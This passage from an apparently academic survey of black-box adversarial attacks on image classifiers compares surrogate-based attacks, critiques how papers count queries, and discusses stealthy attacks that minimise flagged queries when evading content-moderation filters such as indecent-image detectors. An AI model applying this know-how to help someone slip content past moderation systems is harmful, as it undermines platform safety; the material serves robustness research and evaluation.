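$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient and $r_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, which uses only $r_i$, to 1, which uses only $v$. The attacker measures how much the target's loss changes along each direction, then averages the directions, weighting each by its change in loss, much as in NES.

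The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine $\alpha$ between the two gradients and on the number of directions $q$ tested per step. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula with three cases:

$$\lambda^* = 0 \ \text{ if } \ \alpha^2 \le \frac{1}{d+2q-2}, \qquad \lambda^* = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}$$

Between these limits, $\lambda^*$ rises with $\alpha^2$. With $d = 150{,}528$ and the paper's 50 directions per step, the limits are cosines of about 0.0026 and 0.026. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is far above the upper limit, so P-RGF tests no random directions and follows the surrogate for that step.

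To estimate $\alpha$, the attacker takes a small step along $v$ and measures how much the loss changes. That change depends on both the length of the target's gradient and the angle between the gradient and $v$, so the attacker also estimates the length, using ten random directions. The length changes slowly, so the attacker estimates it only once every ten iterations.

The tests used a ResNet-152 surrogate against three other ImageNet networks. The target's answers gave the attacker the loss, which for an untargeted attack requires only the true class's probability. The budget limited the overall (L2) size of the change to an average of about 8/255 per pixel value, in the root-mean-square sense. The numbers are average queries per successful attack:

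| Target | No prior | Tiles only | Surrogate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 910 | 745 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 372 | 331 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 429 | 265 | 232 |

Using the surrogate cut the number of queries by 43% on Inception v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50, which has the same type of architecture as the surrogate. When the attack already used tiles, adding the surrogate cut the number of queries by only 29%, 33% and 46%. On VGG-16, tiles alone gave about three-quarters of the saving from tiles and surrogate combined.

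The attack needed many more queries when the surrogate's weight was fixed. On Inception v3 without tiles, it needed 1,119 queries with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, compared with 745 when $\lambda$ varied. On VGG-16 with tiles, fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5 raised the number of queries from 372 to 634, so relying too heavily on a surrogate is worse than not using one. The surrogate's gradient also became less accurate as the attack went on, and the best weight also fell.

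### Subspace Attack: surrogates trained on fresh images

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the Bandits method but replaces its random test directions with gradients from surrogate models. At each step, the attacker picks one of a few surrogates at random, computes its gradient at the current image, and uses two queries to decide how far to move the running gradient estimate in that direction.

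A few surrogates offer only a few directions, and the attack gets stuck if none of them works on the target. To get more variety, the attacker uses dropout, randomly switching off some of a surrogate's internal units before computing each gradient, so that each one points in a slightly different direction. Dropout mattered more than extra surrogates. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack needed an average of 400 queries with one surrogate and 392 with five.

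Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Yan and colleagues trained their surrogates on images that the targets had not trained on. For ImageNet, they used 75,000 images from the dataset's validation set and a separate collection. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-10.1, only 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to test whether CIFAR-10 classifiers work on new images. In both cases, the surrogates' training images had the same classes as the targets' and came from similar sources, so the distributions still overlapped heavily.

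### TREMBA: searching among likely perturbations

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, argued that a surrogate's gradient at a single picture can mislead an attack, and looked for patterns that fool classifiers more generally. Their attack, TREMBA, has two stages:

1. Train a generator in two parts. The encoder turns a picture into a short code, and the decoder turns the code into a perturbation. Training continues until the perturbations fool the surrogates.
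2. Run NES on the target, changing the code instead of the pixels. Every query then tests a perturbation of a kind that fooled the surrogates.

The surrogates were four public ImageNet classifiers, and the generator trained on 49,000 ImageNet validation images. For targeted attacks, its perturbations contain recognisable features of the target class, such as scales for tench, a fish. The attacker has to train a separate generator for each target class.

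TREMBA's advantage depends on what its generator learned from the surrogates, not only on searching a space with fewer dimensions. AutoZOOM also searches over short codes, but its decoder was trained only to reproduce images, without a classifier. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, AutoZOOM succeeded on 25.8% of images, plain NES on 94.9% and TREMBA on 98.5%, so a smaller search space can lower the success rate. Starting NES from a finished surrogate attack also helped, but it took 6,854 queries, compared with 853 for TREMBA.

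### LeBA: correcting the surrogate during the attack

Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, built on SimBA, the attack that tries small patterns one at a time and keeps those that help. They added three uses of a ResNet-152 surrogate, and their results show what each contributed on Inception v3:

| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
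| SimBA with smoothed patterns, no surrogate | 874.5 |
| Choose pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large | 725.2 |
| Also run a transfer attack at intervals | 295.7 |
| Also retrain the surrogate on the target's answers (LeBA) | 243.8 |

About two-thirds of the saving comes from the repeated transfer attacks. Retraining adjusts the surrogate until its gradient predicts the changes the attacker has observed in the target's scores. The retrained surrogate also helps on later images, cutting the average from 183.0 queries to 151.3 on a second set of 1,000. But retraining didn't help when VGG-16 was the surrogate for Inception v3, where the query count was 336.6 without retraining and 337.8 with it.

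The results for all four attacks, on one ImageNet target each, are:

| Attack | Surrogates' training data | What the target returned | Queries without a surrogate | Queries with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, Inception v3 | ImageNet, same as the target | loss | 1,309 | 745 |
| Subspace Attack, Inception v3 | 75,000 other images, same classes | class scores | 887 (Bandits) | 462 |
| TREMBA, VGG-19, targeted | ImageNet, same as the target | every score | 12,283 (NES) | 853 |
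| LeBA, Inception v3 | ImageNet, same as the target | class probabilities | 874.5 (SimBA) | 243.8 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the budgets, goals and starting methods differ. The reduction in queries also depends on the baseline attack. Yang and colleagues ran Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, on the same images. It used 351.9 queries on Inception v3, so LeBA's reduction was 31% against Square Attack rather than 72%. On VGG-16, Square Attack used slightly fewer queries than LeBA (142.3 against 145.5). On ResNet-50, again the target most like the surrogate, LeBA needed fewer than half as many queries as Square Attack.

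### Do the savings only measure similar models?

Lord and colleagues made the most direct case that these attacks are cheap because the models are alike. Their attack, GFCS, has hardly any machinery:

1. Compute a surrogate's gradient at the current picture and take a fixed step along it.
2. Query the target. Keep the step if the target moved closer to a wrong answer, and otherwise try the opposite step.
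3. If neither works for any surrogate, try random mixtures of the surrogate's class-score gradients until one does, then return to step 1.

With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the median attack took 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3, and at least 98.6% of attacks succeeded on each. Without step 3, success fell to about 59% on VGG-16, 76% on ResNet-50 and 38% on Inception v3. Using four surrogates instead of one, still without step 3, raised success on Inception v3 to 80%. Lord and colleagues conclude that the networks are "very similar to one another" in an important sense. They say it is controversial whether real attackers would have both class scores and a surrogate, and they don't take a side.

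They also tested whether the surrogate helps because it responds to the particular picture. They collected surrogate gradients from many pictures and extracted the most common directions, which SimBA then tried in order. This worked about as well as a fixed list of smooth wave patterns, which requires no surrogate, and far worse than computing a new gradient at each step. So the surrogate helps because it and the target respond similarly to each picture, and general knowledge about images can't replace that.

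This limits the targets to which the savings apply, though the savings are still real because similar models are useful to an attacker. Jalwana and colleagues object to transfer attacks in which the surrogate and target share a dataset and classes. Their objection applies here too, because most of these attacks use surrogates that share both with the target. Suya and colleagues classify the attacks that save queries with a pretrained surrogate under complete data overlap. Among attacks with full-score access, they found only one that used partly overlapping data, and it relied on a trained generator.

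Others cite the same similarity to defend borrowing gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to ignore the strong consistency between vision models. An attacker who can download a ResNet-152 would be foolish not to try it, but as with plain transfer, it may not resemble a private classifier as closely as one ImageNet network resembles another.

A shared training set doesn't guarantee that a surrogate helps either. Huang and Zhang attacked a small MNIST network with P-RGF, using a surrogate that had the same architecture and training data, and succeeded on 68.5% of images, while NES succeeded on 97.9% without a surrogate. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the surrogate may not explain the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared data makes any such attack easy.

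### Defended targets

Several papers tested their attacks on targets with defences that the surrogates lacked. Cheng and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 defended by randomly resizing and padding its inputs. Within 10,000 queries, the success rate was 19.5% without the surrogate and 60.4% with it. Against another defence, which first removes noise from the picture, the surrogate raised the success rate only from 50.3% to 51.4%. Yan and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 hardened with adversarial examples from several models. Their ordinary surrogates cut the average number of queries from 931 to 607.

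The gains from using a surrogate can disappear against stronger defences. Feng and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, and gave earlier surrogate-based attacks adversarially trained surrogates. On CIFAR-10, P-RGF succeeded on 22.9% of images, Subspace Attack on 31.3%, a meta-learned gradient estimator called MetaAttack on 47.1% and TREMBA on 56.2%. SignHunter, which searches over gradient signs without a surrogate, did better than all four, succeeding on 58.1%. That was also close to the 58.5% that Feng and colleagues' own method reached with ordinary surrogates, though their method reached 64.3% with adversarially trained ones.

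*RobustBlack* measured how well attacks work when the surrogate and target differ in robustness. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images with an ordinary surrogate and 67.54% with a robust one. BASES, an attack that uses queries to reweight a group of surrogates, was tested against a highly robust Swin-L, a modern transformer. Its success rate was 1.26% with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence may therefore choose the wrong surrogate.

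These experiments address only part of the criticism, because the surrogates and targets were still trained on the same benchmark. The experiments change how the target was trained or how images are preprocessed before classification.

### Surrogates trained on different data

Yan and colleagues varied the surrogates' training data directly. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using surrogates trained on three sets of images, with and without dropout:

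| Surrogates' training images | Shared with the target | Mean queries, no dropout | Mean queries, dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | 519 | 392 |
| 10,000 | none | 239 | 212 |
| 50,000 | all | 59 | 111 |

Without a surrogate, Bandits needed 713 queries on the same target. With dropout, surrogates trained on 2,000 fresh images cut this by 45%, and surrogates trained on the target's own 50,000 images cut it by 84%. A paper that tested only surrogates trained on the target's images would report nearly twice the reduction.

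The size of the training set changes along with the overlap, so this is not proof that shared images inflate the results. In the dropout column, going from 2,000 images to 10,000 cuts the queries by almost half, with no shared images in either set. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 cuts them by almost half again, while the overlap rises from none to complete. Both steps multiply the number of images by five, so size alone could explain that column. Yan and colleagues similarly credit the improvement to surrogates that generalise better.

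Without dropout, the second step cut the queries by three-quarters, which may reflect the shared images. Those averages are less reliable because they leave out failures, and the failure rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2% to 1.4% down the column, whereas with dropout it never exceeded 0.3%. Training a fourth group of surrogates on 50,000 fresh images would have distinguished between the two explanations.

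Feng and colleagues went further by testing what they call open-set attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the target's training data. In one test on CIFAR-10, they split the images of each class between the surrogates and the target. In a harder test, the surrogates and target had no classes in common. They report that borrowed information can mislead the search when the models differ greatly, but that their method still outperformed the others. To handle such differences, they designed its generator to propose perturbations from the image alone, without the class label.

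Subspace Attack's main results came from surrogates trained without any of the target's training images. Feng and colleagues also list it among the methods that earlier papers had tested with a shared training set, but that is true only of the 50,000-image surrogates.

All these experiments divide up one benchmark or add a close imitation of it. Attacking a commercial service avoids that problem because the attacker doesn't control its training data. Huang and Zhang tried to change the top label that Google Cloud Vision gave to ten ImageNet pictures, with at most 500 queries for each. NES succeeded on seven pictures with an average of 245 queries, and TREMBA succeeded on nine with an average of eight. TREMBA's generator was trained entirely on public ImageNet models, yet it needed far fewer queries than NES, although ten pictures are too few to show how often it would.

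## Counting queries: failures, preparation and flagged requests

Papers usually compare query-based attacks by the average number of queries per image, but they don't all count the same queries. Many leave out images on which the attack failed. The count may also omit queries made beforehand, for instance to train a surrogate. Nearly all papers give every query equal weight, although an attacker can lose an account by sending a moderation system something it flags as pornography.

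### Leaving out the failures

Suppose two attacks may each use up to 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the target on 60% of images and takes 200 queries per success. Attack B fools it on 95% and takes 600. If the average query count covers only successes, A looks three times as efficient as B.

But A also spent 10,000 queries on each image that it never managed to fool. If $p$ is the success rate, $m$ the average over successes and $Q$ the query budget, the average over all images is

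$$\bar{q} = p\,m + (1-p)\,Q$$

This gives $0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}120$ queries for A and $0.95 \times 600 + 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}070$ for B. A now appears to need almost four times as many queries as B.

The successes-only averages also cover different images. B's average includes many images that A fails on, which are probably hard. B might take 150 queries on every image that A can solve and about 1,370 on the 35% that only B can solve, for an average of 600. B would then use fewer queries than A on every image where both succeed, even though its published average would be three times as high.

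For the same reason, a tighter query limit can make an attack look more efficient. In *Prior Convictions*, NES had up to 10,000 queries per image against Inception v3. It succeeded on 77.8% of images, and those successes took 1,735 queries on average. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) ran NES on the same network with a limit of 2,000. It succeeded on 51.2% of images, with an average of 848 queries. The lower limit removed the slow successes, which reduced both the success rate and the average.

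### Medians, curves and the size of the budget

Counting failures at the full budget is better, but the result then depends on the budget. If A and B could use 100,000 queries per image and still failed on the same images, their averages would be 40,120 and 5,570. With a limit of 1,000, the averages would be 520 and 620, so A would rank first. The ranking reverses at a limit of about 1,290. With a very large budget, the corrected average is a poor measure of speed, because A's successes contribute only 120 of the 40,120 queries.

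The full budget is the number of queries the attacker made before giving up. A successful attack on that image might take more queries, or no number might be enough.

A median over all images is less sensitive to the limit. It is the number of queries by which the attack has fooled half of the images, so raising the limit doesn't change it once the success rate is above 50%. (Below 50%, the median equals the limit.) A's median is 200 and B's is 600, so A is ahead again. This comparison holds for the easier half of the images, but A's median would be the same if A failed on all the others. A median over only the successes has the same fault as the mean.

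Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose. Attack A's curve jumps to 60% at 200 queries and stays there. Attack B's stays at zero until 600 queries, then jumps to 95%. An attacker limited to 400 queries would do better with A, and one limited to 600 would do better with B.

Li and colleagues plot these curves and also report the area under each one, which they say allows a better comparison. The area equals the budget minus the corrected average, so only the shape of the curve adds information to that average. On ResNet-50, their own attack averaged 668 queries over all images with a budget of 2,000, and the area under its curve was 1,331.

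### What papers report

The attack that Li and colleagues propose, PPBA, builds its perturbation from smooth wave patterns and favours the changes that have helped so far. They give both averages for every attack in their ImageNet tests, and warn that the successes-only figure gives a false impression when the success rate is low. The difference changes the order in two of their L-infinity tests:

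| Target and attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bandits | 84.9% | 409 | 648 |
| ResNet-50, PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 |
| VGG-16, Bandits | 87.7% | 238 | 454 |
| VGG-16, PPBA | 98.2% | 337 | 367 |

Here the correction favors the paper's own attack, so its authors had good reason to report it. For their test on Google Cloud Vision, they report only the average over successful attacks, which is 314 queries at a success rate of 84%.

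Many papers average query counts over successful attacks only. *Prior Convictions* does this for Bandits, Cheng and colleagues for P-RGF, and Yan and colleagues for Subspace Attack. The practice does little harm if the paper also states the success rate and query limit, because readers can then correct the average themselves.

Including failures in the average can matter even when they are rare. When Subspace Attack used surrogates trained on the target's own images, dropout raised the average for successful attacks from 59 queries to 111, but it also made failures rarer. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the limit, the averages are about 198 without dropout and at most 141 with it.

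In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) left failures out of the main tables and counted each as 10,000 queries in a supplement. Their attack, SWITCH, takes a step along a surrogate's gradient and queries the target. If the step doesn't help, it tries the opposite direction and keeps the better of the two. When neither helps, a variant called SWITCH-RGF uses about 50 more queries on random directions. The NO SWITCH baseline always follows the surrogate's gradient.

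The figures below are for untargeted, L2-bounded attacks on PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 classifier. RGF is the random-direction method without a surrogate.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean, successes only | Mean, all images | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO SWITCH | 39.8% | 152 | 6,077 | 10,000 |
| SWITCH | 90% | 490 | 1,442 | 83 |
| SWITCH-RGF | 100% | 555 | 555 | 369 |
| Bandits | 100% | 692 | 692 | 474 |
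| Square Attack | 99.8% | 767 | 786 | 436 |
| SignHunter | 97% | 794 | 1,070 | 510 |
| RGF | 100% | 1,173 | 1,173 | 1,020 |

NO SWITCH has the best average in the main table but the worst in the supplement. SWITCH falls from second place to eighth of the nine attacks in the full comparison, behind even RGF, yet it has by far the lowest median. It succeeds with very few queries on most images but never succeeds on a tenth of them.

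Whether that is good depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer with thousands of pictures can drop the difficult ones, so running SWITCH and giving up early would work well. Someone who has to get one particular picture past the classifier would be better off with SWITCH-RGF. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend SWITCH for very small query budgets and acknowledge that its success rate levels off too low when the budget is large.

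The correction doesn't always overturn the main result. On another CIFAR-10 network, WRN-28, SWITCH's average rises from 139 queries to 407 but is still the lowest, with SWITCH-RGF next at 695. Against a large network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SWITCH's average rises from 307 to 588, while every rival averages at least 1,890.

Counting failures also changes the averages of well-known attacks considerably, especially in targeted tests, where failures are common. In a targeted attack on the same TinyImageNet network, Bandits succeeded on only 36.8% of images, and its average rose from 4,229 queries to 7,876 when failures were included.

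The corrected average can't replace the success rate, though. In targeted attacks on a third TinyImageNet classifier, SWITCH averaged 3,457 queries over all images and RGF averaged 4,512, but SWITCH failed on 25.3% of images and RGF on only 12.5%. SWITCH still had the lower average because its successful attacks used few enough queries to offset the extra failures.

### Queries made before the attack

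Some attackers query the target many times before they perturb any picture. They may need its labels to train a surrogate or its scores to tune a generator. The attack by Inkawhich and colleagues sends clean pictures to the target to learn which of its classes resemble the surrogate's. A label-only attack may also use queries to find its starting image. This search often takes few queries, because one is enough to confirm that the target labels a photograph of a leopard "leopard", but each picture that gets a different label adds another query to the count.

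If preparation takes $F$ queries and each attack then takes $v$, the cost per image over $n$ images is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Suya and colleagues give the extreme case of DiSGUIDE, an extraction method that uses queries to build a copy of the target without needing any of the target's training data. It takes at least 4 million queries for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. That averages 4,000 queries per image over 1,000 images, the number that both Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues attacked, and 4 per image over a million.

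Bandits needed 692 queries per image on PyramidNet-272 with no preparation. Even if the copy were so good that every later attack took no queries, extracting it would save queries only after about 5,800 images. A paper that tested the copy on 1,000 images and left out the 4 million extraction queries would report close to zero queries for an attack that used almost six times as many as Bandits.

The 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues needs far fewer queries. It starts with 150 images and doubles the set about six times, so it makes at most about 9,600 queries and needs no more after that. This averages less than one query per digit over the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set, but someone who wants to alter a single digit still has to make all of the queries.

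Spreading the preparation queries over many images is fair if the attacker will attack that many images on the same target, as a spam operation working against one large platform might. Someone who wants to get past a face matcher once should count all the preparation queries against that one image. The target model also has to stay in use for all the planned attacks. If its owner replaces it after 50,000 attacks, the 4 million queries come to 80 per image, however many more attacks the attacker had planned.

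The preparation must also be useful for every image in the count. TREMBA uses local surrogates to train a generator for a single target class. If an attack trained such a generator by querying the target model instead, it would have to divide those queries among only the images aimed at that class.

Even a fair average doesn't show that the preparation comes first. If a service blocks the attacker after 100,000 queries, a 4-million-query extraction ends before the first attack, and the attacker never reaches the million images that would make the average low. Suya and colleagues call such requirements unrealistic for attackers with few resources, although they note that the attacker needs to do the work only once. Reporting $F$ and $v$ separately lets readers calculate the average for their own $n$.

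Some attacks prepare while they run, which makes it harder to separate preparation from the attack itself. LeBA, for example, retrains its surrogate as it goes, which saves queries on later images, so an attacker with only one image to alter wouldn't get the lower average query count.

### Queries that set off an alarm

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for systems that detect bad content. Uploading an ordinary selfie to a social network attracts no attention, but if the network's filter flags an upload as pornography, the user may face limits on posting or lose the account.

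They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a class that the system blocks. Only the classifier's answer counts. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example is not, whatever it shows. The attacker's cost is

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one.

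Debenedetti and colleagues applied this measure to five existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as the blocked one. They counted queries until the median perturbation had shrunk to 10 in the L2 norm or 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Every image has some perturbation size at any point in such an attack, so the median doesn't leave out failures, but it describes only the middle image.

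| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries are flagged in every row of the table, because these attacks work along the boundary between the blocked class and the rest. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, even RayS, the attack with the fewest flagged queries, uses up about 25 accounts on one picture.

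Score-based attacks do worse. They start from the original picture, which the filter blocks, and stay on the blocked side of the boundary until they succeed, so nearly every query is flagged. Even Square Attack and similar methods, which need few queries, would give a security filter dozens of chances to react. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that such a filter would return scores at all.

A transfer attack makes no flagged queries while the attacker prepares the picture, although the target flags a failed candidate when the attacker submits it. However, training a surrogate on the target's answers does produce flagged queries, because the surrogate needs examples of blocked content as well as harmless content.

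### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

The eggs in the paper's title come from an old puzzle in which you have to find the highest floor of a building from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. With only one egg, you must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Many label-only attacks involve the same problem, with flagged queries in place of broken eggs, because they repeatedly measure how far the boundary is along a line between a harmless-looking image and the original.

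Suppose that the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length:

- Repeated halving takes about 10 queries, and about five of them are flagged.
- Moving from the safe end in steps of a thousandth takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.
- Moving in coarse steps first, then in fine ones, takes at most about 64 queries, with two flagged.

RayS can do even better because it only needs to know that a new direction is an improvement. The search can stop once the distance has fallen by 10%, often before any query has been flagged.

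This doesn't help with queries that only test whether a random change keeps the wrong label. HopSkipJump spends 93% of its queries on such tests in the L2 setting. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore modified it to use the gradient estimate from OPT, an older attack that measures the full distance to the boundary in every random direction. OPT uses many queries in total, but with the slow search each measurement needs only one flagged query.

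Across ImageNet and two yes-or-no tasks, detecting dogs and detecting indecent images, the new versions cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The ImageNet results show what this costs:

| Attack and search | Flagged queries divided by | Other queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, small steps, early stopping | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| RayS, coarse then fine, early stopping | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| OPT, small steps | 7.3 | 352 |
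| OPT, coarse then fine | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Sign-OPT, small steps, retuned | 1.8 | 387 |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's estimate, small steps | 1.6 | 1,419 |

The coarse-then-fine RayS makes fewer queries of both kinds than the original. OPT has the largest reduction, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, partly because it started so high; the unmodified HopSkipJump needs only 953. With the coarse-then-fine search, OPT still needs about 1,200 flagged queries, more than the unmodified HopSkipJump.

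Small-step RayS more than triples the number of unflagged queries, but the original makes only about 84, so the total rises from 328 to roughly 390. HopSkipJump goes from about 800 unflagged queries to 1.1 million and avoids about 340 flagged ones. By the cost formula, small-step RayS is worth using once a flagged query costs 50% more than an ordinary one. The HopSkipJump version is worth using only if the extra cost of a flagged query is about 3,300 times the cost of an ordinary one.

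Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the real ratio for Facebook and Twitter is between 1,000 and 10,000, which they call an educated guess based on the platforms' published rules. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The break-even point for HopSkipJump falls inside the estimated range, so the modified attack could be either more or less efficient than the original. Debenedetti and colleagues think their L2 attacks are probably impractical.

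Those rules also fit the formula badly because penalties come in steps. A Facebook account receives almost no penalty for its first six violations, then a one-day restriction for the seventh.

They also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures and a visible perturbation of 32/255. The original needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. (Another passage in the paper puts the increase in total queries at 21%, but these figures make it 38%.) At seven violations per account, the stealthy version reduces the accounts an attacker needs per picture from 25 to 12, which is still a lot.

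### When harmless queries also cost something

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the stealthy attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. They estimate that the stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a platform with Twitter's limits, 100 violations would use up 10 accounts, while a million posts would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time they reached the daily limit.

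Debenedetti and colleagues' figures imply a smaller ratio, nearer 190,000 to 100, but the objection still holds. Attacking one picture would take about 60 accounts for the violations and 470 for the posts. An attacker could spread the posts over the 60 accounts by taking eight days, so the answer depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

Salmani and colleagues count an unflagged query as 1 and a flagged one as $c^*$, which can take any value:

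$$\text{total cost} = c^* \cdot N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

Ordinary label-only attacks are in effect designed for $c^* = 1$, and stealthy ones for an infinite $c^*$. The new method adjusts an attack to the ratio $c^*$. It replaces repeated halving with a search that tests a point $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the safe end of the interval. This point is the middle when $c^* = 1$ and very close to the safe end when $c^*$ is huge. The method also moves the random queries used to estimate gradients further into the safe region, so fewer are flagged.

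They compared attacks by the median L2 perturbation reached at a fixed total cost. For HopSkipJump on one ImageNet classifier, the results were:

| Cost of a flagged query | Total cost allowed | Original | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The adjustment makes little difference when flagged queries count only slightly more than others. When they count twice as much, it slightly increases the perturbation for the GeoDA attack, from 2.80 to 2.93. When they count 100 or 1,000 times as much, it roughly halves the perturbation for HopSkipJump.

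Salmani and colleagues also compared four adjusted attacks with the stealthy HopSkipJump, first at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000 and then by flagged queries alone. All four did better in every comparison, even the last, which used the measure the stealthy attack was designed for. One of the four was HopSkipJump with its own style of gradient estimate, so borrowing OPT's seems to have been unnecessary.

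An attacker has to choose $c^*$ in advance, and platforms don't publish it. A rough guess may be good enough when only flagged queries count, since the adjusted attacks performed best in that test even though $c^*$ was set to 100,000 rather than infinity.

Both measures count an unflagged query the same, whatever the attacker sent before it. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an attack's successive queries closely resemble one another, so a monitor that remembers recent queries can notice them without waiting for the classifier to flag anything. Attackers can hide by sending unrelated pictures in between, but that adds more queries. A search that approaches the boundary in hundreds of tiny steps sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so the attacks that trigger the fewest flags may be among the easiest for such a monitor to catch. Debenedetti and colleagues left these monitors out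 of their measure.

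## Access to the model's exact input, and tests on deployed services

In most published tests of black-box attacks, the target runs on the researcher's own computer, and the attack passes it an array of pixel values. Users of a real service upload a file, and the service changes the picture several times before the network receives it. An attack that skips those changes relies on direct access to the network's input, which the usual definitions of "black-box" don't mention.

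### From the uploaded file to the network

A typical image-classification service prepares an upload like this:

1. Decode the file, often a JPEG, into a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Resize the grid, because most classifiers expect images of one size.
3. Crop the edges, if the network's makers did so in their own tests.
4. Scale the numbers to the range that the network saw in training.

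Image preprocessing differs between models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, prepared images for a ResNet-50 by resizing them to 256×256 and keeping the central 224×224 pixels. Inception v3 takes 299×299 images.

Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, write a whole service as three functions in a row:

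$$\text{API}(x) = \text{post}(\text{dnn}(\text{pre}(x)))$$

Here pre prepares the picture, dnn is the network, and post trims the output, for instance to the top $k$ labels. In their definition of black-box access, the attacker doesn't know the exact form of any of the three. They point out that earlier work on black-box attacks typically left out pre, so that $\text{pre}(x) = x$. The dispute over scores and labels is about post, and researchers have paid much less attention to pre.

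An attacker who edits the 224×224 array directly must already know the network's input shape. That knowledge also makes the search much smaller. A 1,000×750 colour photograph has 2.25 million values, about 15 times as many as the array, and most of them may not matter. Simple bilinear interpolation computes each output pixel from the four nearest input pixels, so an array of 224×224 pixels can draw on at most 27% of the photograph's pixels. Changing any of the others does nothing. (Software that smooths the photograph before shrinking it uses more of them, but each one then counts for less.)

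Cropping wastes queries too. Cropping a 256×256 image to 224×224 discards 23% of it, and an attacker who tests a change in the discarded border learns nothing. An attacker with full-score access can see that the scores didn't change, though.

Editing the array also avoids the rounding that happens when a picture is saved to a file. JPEG, a lossy format, splits the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. This can erase faint pixel-by-pixel changes. Lossless files normally round too, because they store pixel values as whole numbers. If an attack estimates a gradient by changing values by 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, each change is about a quarter of one pixel level, and saving the picture will usually erase it.

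*FAdeML* (2018) had already raised a similar objection about noise filters. Most attacks assumed access to the filter's output, and getting that access in practice would require tampering with the hardware.

An attacker who submits their own picture can first shrink it to a common input size, and can save it without loss if the service accepts a format such as PNG. These options don't help if the attack must work on a full-size photograph, or if the picture passes through a website that recompresses every upload.

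### The charge against six papers

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, argue that well-known attacks gained an unfair advantage from mistakes in how they queried the target. They cite six papers: the 2018 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on restricted settings, and the papers that introduced Bandits, SimBA, Square Attack, *Guessing Smart* and the parsimonious attack. The alleged mistakes are adding the perturbation after encoding, adding it after resizing, and sending pixel values that no image file could contain.

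Wu and colleagues mostly don't say which paper made which mistake. The first paper they list also includes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, where the altered skiing picture had to go through the service's real upload path, so their criticism can apply only to the paper's ImageNet tests.

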